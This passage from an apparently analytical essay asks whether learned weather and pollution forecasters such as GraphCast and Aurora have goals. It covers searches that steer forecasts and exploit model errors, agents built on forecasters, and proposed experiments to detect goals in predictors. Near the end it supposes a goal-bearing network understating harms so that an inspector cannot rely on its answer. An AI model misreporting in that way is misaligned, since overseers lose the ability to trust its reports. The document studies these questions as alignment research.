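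The atmosphere has no natural weekly cycle, but traffic follows the working week and leaves a weekly pattern in the air over some cities. *Satellite evidence for changes in the NO2 weekly cycle over large cities* (Stavrakou, Müller and colleagues, 2020) reports significant weekly cycles of nitrogen dioxide, a gas produced by engines and other burning, in 115 of 274 cities between 2005 and 2017.

It is less certain that Aurora's training data contain the weekly cycle in pollution. ECMWF, which runs CAMS, describes seasonal and daily emission cycles in one configuration for greenhouse gases but does not mention a weekly one. The pollution system may be different, and satellite measurements could also bring a weekly cycle into the records. Someone could check Aurora by running it twice from the same starting state, labelled once as a Wednesday and once as a Sunday. If Aurora has learned the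 weekly cycle, the Sunday forecast should have less nitrogen dioxide over the cities where satellites measure a weekend drop.

In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry*, Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) reduced the internal numbers of this version of Aurora to the three combinations that varied most and drew them as coloured maps. Most of the maps showed weather and geography. One, from the stage that turns internal numbers back into a forecast, had a pattern that may resemble human activity. Hu and colleagues caution that this pattern may simply reflect the fixed emissions maps that Aurora receives.

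Even if Aurora represents the working week, this is a very small step towards representing purposes. It could learn that pollution falls on Sundays much as it learns that temperature falls at night, without representing that people drive to work, let alone why. A better test of the narrow-data explanation would use data on people who change their plans when something gets in their way.

Pollution data differ importantly from weather data because forecasts can affect them. Bodnar and colleagues note that air-quality warnings usually depend on thresholds for fine particles, which Aurora forecasts. If a city bans cars whenever a forecast exceeds the threshold, the forecast will lower the pollution it predicted. Aurora's training records end in May 2022, before the model existed, so they contain no reactions to its forecasts. A version trained on later records could learn from such reactions,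 and the effect of forecasts on pollution could be far larger than any effect of weather forecasts on the weather.

### Doubts about safe prediction

Some AI safety researchers accept that today's base models have no goals but doubt that useful predictors will stay that way. They argue that original research keeps running into obstacles nobody has recorded, and that a system that reliably gets past them must be choosing its steps based on where they lead. Any system that can do research must therefore contain goal-directed computation, whatever loss it was trained on. On this view, it is a mistake to fear reinforcement learning but trust prediction, because two systems equally good at research would both need this kind of computation.

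One reply is that a system can pursue whatever goal the situation calls for without pursuing the same goal everywhere. Research seems to require only this flexible kind of system, and a base model that imitates a landlord in one text and a tenant in the next is already a weak example. Critics answer that such a system would be unstable. A person who cared about money every day except Tuesday would regret each Tuesday's losses by Wednesday and try to change, and a system engaged in a long project might likewise get rid of aims that interfered with it. This is plausible for a system that can notice and alter its own aims, but the argument relies on an analogy with people, and neither side has measured how strong the pressure to drop such aims would be.

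GraphCast's success doesn't resolve this doubt. It forecasts better than a physics-based system without choosing steps for their results, but weather forecasting never requires choosing steps that way. The atmosphere doesn't react to forecasts, and a cleverer plan wouldn't extend the ten-day limit on GraphCast's skill. GraphCast shows that a model can do a difficult task without goals, but research may require them.

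Critics also question whether a text predictor merely imitates writers. Some web pages print a hash, a short code computed from a piece of text, and then the text itself. Computing the hash is easy, but recovering the text from it is hard. The page's writer started with the text, computed the hash, and put it above the text. A network that reads from left to right sees the hash first, so to predict the text it would have to recover it from the hash, which no writer did. It would fail if the hash was good. If the hash was weak, it might succeed, and it would then have an ability that the people it learned from lacked. An ability isn't a goal, but the example shows that a predictor's abilities aren't necessarily limited to those of the people who wrote its training data.

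Without experiments or prior assumptions, a model can learn from passive data which things occur together but not which causes which. Some critics conclude that a predictor that never acts will always understand the world less well than one that experiments, and that the builders of safe predictors will therefore fall behind.

Weather models suggest that, for some subjects, a model can learn cause and effect without running experiments. Pangu-Weather never experimented on the atmosphere, but it still gave qualitatively correct responses when Hakim and Masanam heated the tropics or removed the water vapour from a growing hurricane. Causes come before effects, and ERA5 records most of what affects the weather over the next few hours, so few hidden causes are left to distort what the network learns.

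Aurora learned to forecast air pollution from a record that leaves out an important cause, emissions. Hu and colleagues added 5 parts per billion of nitrogen oxides to the air everywhere in Aurora's input. Compared with the unaltered forecast, the median level of ozone near the ground was 6.1 parts per billion lower after 12 hours, which fits the known chemistry over much of the globe, and 0.5 higher after 72 hours. They can't tell whether these changes reflect the chemistry or a learned association between the gas and continuing emissions. The two go together in real data, because more gas in the air usually means more traffic or industry upwind. Data about economies and conversations have hidden causes of this kind nearly everywhere, so the critics' point is stronger there than in meteorology.

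A predictor without goals could still give dangerous answers. If asked how to cure a disease, it might accurately describe a plan whose first step is to build a powerful agent. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose is meant to withhold such answers. GraphCast doesn't have this problem because a weather forecast can't contain a plan.

### How little GraphCast tells us

GraphCast differs from a language model in several ways at once:

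| System | Agents in the data | Description of the system in the data | Reward for outcomes | Influence on later training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | None | None | None | None, since its records end in 2017 |
| Aurora, pollution version | Only traces, such as emissions | None | None | None so far, but possible through pollution warnings |
| Decision Transformer | Players who act, sometimes at random | None | None during training, but the data include each game's rewards | None |
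| Base language model | Many writers with aims | Texts about language models | None | Its output can end up in text that later models learn from |
| Language model after reinforcement learning | As above | As above | Yes | Strong, since it learns from its own attempts |

The last column can matter even without a reward for outcomes. If engineers repeatedly trained a model on its own output, keeping the texts it had predicted best, it might end up repeating the same few words, because repetitive text is the easiest to predict. The engineers' selection would fully explain this without the model needing to prefer anything, even though from outside it might look as if the model were arranging its world to suit itself.

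Because GraphCast has "none" in every column, both explanations give it a high probability of being goalless, and observing that it has no goals can't do much to separate them. Suppose we start with even odds. If learning to predict never creates goals by itself, let the probability that GraphCast is goalless be 0.99, which leaves a little room for accidents. If it lacks goals only because of its narrow data, let the probability be 0.97. After we learn that GraphCast is goalless, the probability of the first explanation is

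0.99 / (0.99 + 0.97) = 50.5%

The numbers are invented, but similar values give a similar result. With these numbers, it would take about 108 independent weather models to raise the probability of the first explanation to 90%. Real weather models are far from independent, since most learned from ERA5. If we are only fairly sure that GraphCast has no goals, the same calculation gives an even smaller change.

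A model trained on broader data would be a much better test because the two explanations lead to different predictions about it. Suppose the broader model has a 90% chance of being goalless under the first explanation and a 50% chance under the second. Finding no goal would then raise the probability of the first explanation from 50% to 64%, and finding one would lower it to 17%. If researchers could detect only half of the goals that exist, finding none would be weaker evidence, raising the probability to just 56%.

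A language model that predicts text well will write purposeful letters whether or not it has purposes, so both explanations predict what Andreas describes. Evidence about the network itself, such as a preference that stayed the same whichever writer it was imitating, would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Changing one factor at a time

GraphCast and a chatbot differ in every column of the table, and also in the size and design of their networks. If the chatbot turned out to have a goal, we wouldn't know which difference was responsible. Researchers would learn more by comparing networks that differ in only one respect.

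To test the effect of agents in the data, researchers could simulate two worlds of moving dots. Currents would carry the dots in one world, while the dots in the other would look for food and go around any barrier in their way. The researchers would adjust the random noise until both worlds were equally predictable, then train identical networks on each. If learning to predict agents creates goals, some of the networks trained on the food-seeking dots should acquire them, but none of the others should.

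To detect a goal, the researchers could let the trained network's forecasts influence the dots, in situations where any of several forecasts would come true if announced. Accuracy wouldn't favor any one of these forecasts over the others. A consistent lean towards a particular result, such as dots gathering in one corner, would be evidence of a preference, provided the dots didn't already tend to gather there in the training data. The researchers could then reverse the effect of the forecasts and retrain the network on new records to see whether the lean adapted.

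Researchers could test self-description by training two language models on the same text, but replacing the passages about AI in one model's copy with passages on other subjects. This filtering would miss some indirect references to AI, so a small difference between the models would be hard to interpret.

Testing the effect of reward requires more care, because reinforcement learning changes the data as well as the training signal. Researchers could train one copy of a base model by reinforcement learning, and train a second copy to predict the texts the first produced during its training, including the failures. If only the first copy acquired a stable preference, the reward would be the likely cause. If both did, selecting purposeful text would be enough to produce one, much as selecting successful games was in the experiment with the key and the door.

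A simulation of city pollution could test whether a model's influence on its later training data changes its forecasts. Officials in two copies of the same city would restrict traffic whenever smog was forecast. The first model would issue the forecasts for one city and retrain every month on what followed. The second would retrain on records from the other city, where the forecasts came from another source. Both models' training data would include people's reactions to forecasts, but only the first model's would include reactions to its own. If only the first model shifted towards forecasts that made pollution easier to predict, its influence over the data would be the likely cause.

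All of these experiments can be run on small networks, which makes them affordable but limits what they could show. Wu and colleagues found that preparation for later tokens depends on a network's size. The same might be true of goals, so finding none in a small network would not rule them out in a large one.

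## What happens when someone adds a goal to a weather model?

People can use a weather model to pursue a goal without changing the model. They choose the weather they want in a forecast, and a search program alters the model's input until the forecast comes close to it. Researchers have done this with GraphCast, GenCast, Aurora and other models to explain past forecast errors and to move simulated hurricanes. The combined system has a goal, but the weather model still gives the same output for the same input.

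### Searching through a forecaster

The search runs the forecaster, measures how far the forecast is from the target, and works out how each input number affects that distance. It then changes the inputs slightly and starts again:

new input = old input − η × (change in distance per unit change in input)

Here η sets the size of each change. The search uses gradient descent, as training does, but it changes the input and leaves the network's internal numbers fixed.

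A toy forecaster doubles its input, and distance is the squared difference between forecast and target. With an input of 3, it forecasts 6. If the target is 10 and the step size η is 0.1, the search changes the input to 4.6 and then 4.92, which gives forecasts of 9.2 and 9.84. If the target is 2, the search changes the input to 1.4 and then 1.08, which gives forecasts of 2.8 and 2.16. The forecaster doubles its input in both cases, and the searches differ only in the target, which people choose.

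The search also responds to the test that Kenton and colleagues use to detect agents, which checks whether a system behaves differently when its choices no longer affect the outcome. If the input no longer affected the forecast, changing it would not change the forecast's distance from the goal, so the search would leave the input alone. By this test, the forecaster and search together adapt to the effects of their choices, but the forecaster alone does not.

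The goal can be to match weather that really happened. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, searched for starting states that would have improved GraphCast's forecasts. They used a version with a one-degree grid and began from two ERA5 states a day throughout 2020, 732 in all. They measured each forecast's distance from the recorded weather with GraphCast's training loss. They first fitted two days of weather, then gradually extended the period to two weeks. At ten days, the new forecasts had 86% less error than the originals on average, and the smallest reduction was 77%. For 61 of the dates, they extended the search to 32 days, and useful skill lasted for 27.5 days.

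This method can't forecast future weather, because the search needs the later weather as its target. The changes it made were about as large as the usual errors in an estimate of the current weather, so it may have found a more accurate starting state, which should help other models too. When Vonich and Hakim gave the new states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by 21% on day four, its largest improvement, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather can use only part of the altered input, which explains some of the gap, but the search had probably also found changes that compensate for GraphCast's own errors.

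A later experiment supports this. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, repeated the search for 36 dates in 2017, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. When a change helped GraphCast alone, they made a small adjustment to GraphCast's internal numbers instead. They measured the error in the height of the 500-hectopascal surface over ten days:

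| Search | Error reduction in GraphCast | Error reduction in Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts any change that helps GraphCast | 79% | 14% |
| Accepts only changes that help both models | 31% | 21% |

Both rows show the effect of the new starting states without the adjustments to GraphCast. In the same study, adjusting GraphCast and leaving the starting states unchanged improved its forecasts about as much. The researchers now doubt that their earlier result shows that weather can be predicted 30 days ahead, because they can't tell how much of the improvement is real correction and how much is overfitting to one particular stretch of weather.

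Whatever goal someone adds to a weather model, the search accepts any input that brings the forecast closer to the target, including one that works only because the model is wrong.

### Asking for less rain or a different storm track

The target can also be weather that someone would prefer. In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) used GenCast to look for changes that would reduce extreme rainfall. They took all 219 events in 2022 that passed a fixed threshold and drew a box around each, extending two degrees in every direction. The method alters temperature and wind 12 hours into the forecast to reduce its loss, which is the average rainfall in the box over the following 12 hours.

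The method nudges the partly finished state towards less rain at every stage of GenCast's noise removal except the last, and the stages after each nudge help keep the result close to realistic weather. The gentlest setting reduced rainfall in the box by 31% on average and the strongest by 85%. In the examples Ueyama and colleagues show, some of the rain moved to neighbouring regions, as it plausibly would in the real atmosphere.

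A cruder search, which changed the weather state directly, cut the rain by 95%. But in some cases the rain vanished with no increase nearby. The search also made its largest changes high in the atmosphere, where they should have had little effect on such storms. It did better on its target partly by exploiting GenCast's errors. People can also use such methods to alter a model's input and mislead its users.

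In other studies the target is a change in a storm. Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, used the learned model FuXi to find the small change in starting conditions that would most alter the forecast around a typhoon five days later. They want to understand forecast errors, not control storms, so their target favours no particular direction. For Typhoon Chanthu, the change they found moved the predicted track west by more than 1,400 kilometres. The same change produced a similar shift in WRF, a physics-based model, so the search probably did not just exploit a flaw in FuXi.

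When Pu and colleagues asked for the largest effect after 24 hours, the search mostly changed the air near the typhoon's centre. When they asked for the largest effect after five days, it also changed the winds over western China, more than 2,000 kilometres away. The second result came from a forecaster that predicts a few hours at a time and a search that repeatedly identified which changes mattered, though a person might describe it as a far-sighted plan.

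*Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model* (2026) applies a related idea to Hurricane Sandy. The researchers identified places where small disturbances grow quickly. Adding idealised heating there in the Aurora model, six days before landfall, shifted the predicted track. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) has the opposite target, worse weather. Its search with NeuralGCM found starting states that led to a heatwave 3.7 °C hotter than the extremes in a 75-member ensemble. Such a search can help people prepare for the worst plausible case, but someone who wanted a cooler summer could use the same model.

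None of this requires machine learning. *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025) sets out the same problem for a physics-based model, including a version called model predictive control, in which the controller plans a series of interventions, carries out the first, measures the result and plans again. Searching for interventions takes less computation with learned models because they run quickly and software can calculate how each input affects the forecast. Researchers can also steer forecasts by changing features inside a network, as *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) does with features for rising air and low-level spin.

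### From a simulated storm to a real one

A program can warm a region of simulated air by changing numbers in a file, but steering a real storm this way would require equipment to warm the real air. The comparison of search methods does not assume any particular technique for doing this. Ueyama and colleagues did not test their changes in a physics-based model, and they warn that unbalanced changes might quickly die away in one. When they tried examples in GraphCast, rainfall decreased in India and Brazil but only partly in Japan.

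The model's starting state is uncertain too, because it is an estimate of the current weather. The change that moved Chanthu was about as large as the usual error in such an estimate, so even if someone could make that change in the real atmosphere, the storm might go somewhere else.

*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) describes an algorithm that works out when, where and how to intervene once people have specified an objective, but it says that its results do not confirm that the method is practical. In *Ensemble Kalman-guided model predictive path integral control for spatially localized suppression* (2026), Kuroki, Hashimoto and colleagues say that influencing extreme weather "remains far from operational practice".

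In Gizmodo's *Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land*, Huang, one of the researchers, calls the hurricane work a proof of concept. She says a working system would need to keep steering the storm towards the open ocean and correct its course at each step. Such a system could still use the same Aurora model, but it would pursue its goal more persistently than a single search does because it would respond whenever the storm failed to move as planned.

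### Agents that use forecasters

An AI agent could use a forecaster more flexibly than the search programs above, which do one narrow job. Suppose a shipping company gives a language-model agent the task of getting a cargo to Rotterdam on time, and lets it run GraphCast. The forecast shows a storm on the usual route, so the agent sends the ship further south. If the company then decides that saving fuel matters more than arriving on time, the agent may choose another route, but GraphCast will still give it the same forecast from the same starting state.

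The company gives the agent a goal in its instructions, and the agent chooses a route to meet it. The agent might also have picked up aims of its own during training, and GraphCast's forecasts would help it pursue those just as well. GraphCast makes the agent more capable but adds no preference about where the ship goes.

An agent can also learn by practicing on a forecaster's predictions. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) concerns a layer of fluid heated from below, in which warm fluid rises and cool fluid sinks. The researchers trained a network to predict the flow, then used reinforcement learning to train a controller on those predictions. With some practice in a full simulation as well, the controller matched the best existing control performance and took less time to train.

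The controller brought the fluid into states unlike the predictor's training data, which made the controller perform worse. The researchers then took the controller into account when they trained the predictor. The training data for a predictor trained this way can depend on what an agent did with its earlier predictions. The predictor may still have no goal, but the argument based on GraphCast's fixed record no longer applies to it.

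### Does learning to predict help an agent act?

If accurate prediction were most of what an agent needs, each better forecaster would bring us closer to a capable agent. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea by giving a language model of about 7 billion parameters household tasks described in text, such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin.

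Before the test, they trained the model to predict what it would observe after each action, and rewarded predictions that resembled the true observation. A second copy received rewards for resembling real observations taken from unrelated moments, so it was learning the wrong answers. For a third copy, a coin toss decided each reward. When the agents could choose from a list of possible actions, the results were:

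| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| True observations | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| Mismatched observations | 27% | 35% | 83% |
| Coin toss | 53% | 30% | 87% |

The model trained on wrong answers predicted much worse than the untrained one, but it completed three times as many tasks on its first attempt. When the agents had to write their own actions without a list, the model trained on wrong answers also did better than the one trained on true observations, with 15% success against 9%.

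Che and colleagues found that all the trained models considered more actions and spent less time repeating themselves. In one example, a model trained on wrong answers reasoned that the microwave wouldn't heat the apple, tried it anyway, and succeeded. The results from a second text environment add little because every version completed fewer than 2% of tasks on the first attempt.

Accuracy still matters for some agents. The storm-steering programs search through their predictions before acting, so if the forecaster is inaccurate, they will find changes that work only in the forecaster. Nothing in this experiment required the agents to search that way. The experiment does show that training which seems to be about prediction can improve an agent for other reasons, so better performance is poor evidence that the agent understands its surroundings better.

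### Does calling an output a move make the model an agent?

Some critics of goalless AI doubt that the distinction between predictors and agents means much. They give the example of a network that classifies chess moves by quality, which has no more obvious purpose than one that classifies photographs. But if someone adds a line of code that plays the top-rated move, the result is a chess program. The network hasn't changed, so the critics conclude that the difference lies in whether people call its outputs classifications or moves.

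The added line makes the difference because it selects a move and plays it, while the name has no effect. If the line selected the lowest-rated move instead, the same ratings would help a player who was trying to lose.

The chess example also supports the critics more than a weather model would. A chess rating already ranks moves by how well they lead to a win, so most of the work of pursuing that goal is done before anyone adds the line. If someone retrained the network on games in which the checkmated player wins, its ratings would change to match. GraphCast's output doesn't rank outcomes, so a forecast of 31 °C over Paris doesn't indicate whether that is better than 25 °C.

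Suppose we turned GraphCast's forecasts into actions by connecting it to a machine that could set the atmosphere to any state and made each forecast come true. The machine would change the weather only where a forecast was wrong, and after a few days it would be replacing sharp storms with blurred averages. GraphCast would still not be choosing forecasts for their effects, though an observer might think it preferred smooth weather. If engineers rewired the machine to do the opposite of what each forecast described, GraphCast would give the same forecast from the same state.

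That answer holds only while the training data stays fixed. If engineers retrained GraphCast on weather the machine had made, its forecasts would be self-fulfilling, and the training loss would no longer determine which forecast it should give.

An agent can need very little beyond a good predictor, as the critics rightly say. Ueyama and colleagues' method takes about eight seconds per event. People could also build such a system without thinking of it as an agent. If a power company automatically starts its gas plants whenever GraphCast forecasts calm weather, the forecaster becomes part of a system that maintains the electricity supply. As with the thermostat, the designers give the system its purpose.

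### The network and the system around it

A network and the system that contains it can therefore differ in whether they have a goal. If all the danger came from goals inside networks, developers could make AI safe by choosing suitable data and losses and checking what the networks had learned.

In the rainfall experiments, GenCast had no goal for where rain should fall, and its forecasts showed the extra rain in neighbouring regions. The search did not account for that rain because its target covered only one box. If such a method worked on real storms, it could protect one town by flooding the next, even if the forecaster it used was accurate and had no goals.

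A search can also undermine one argument for trusting a goalless predictor, that its errors are unlikely to all favour a harmful plan by chance. The search tries many inputs and keeps those that favour its target, so it can collect errors that help the target even if nothing in the network coordinated them. Bengio and colleagues' argument for their predictor's safety does not extend to agentic systems that people build on top of it.

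The practical questions about the whole system are who sets the target, what it omits, what the search may change, and whether its output controls real equipment. These questions matter however the forecaster was trained. It is also useful for the network itself to have no goal, which we can miss if we look only at whole systems. When the goal is in a separate target, people can read, change or delete it. An inspector can also run the same forecaster on a proposed intervention to see how much rain the neighbours would get.

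If the network itself had the goal of moving the rain, it might understate the neighbours' share, and the inspector could not rely on its answer. Without such a goal, the remaining risk is ordinary error, which may be large for inputs selected by a search. A second model can catch some of these errors, as Pangu-Weather did for GraphCast, but both models learned from ERA5 and may share some mistakes.
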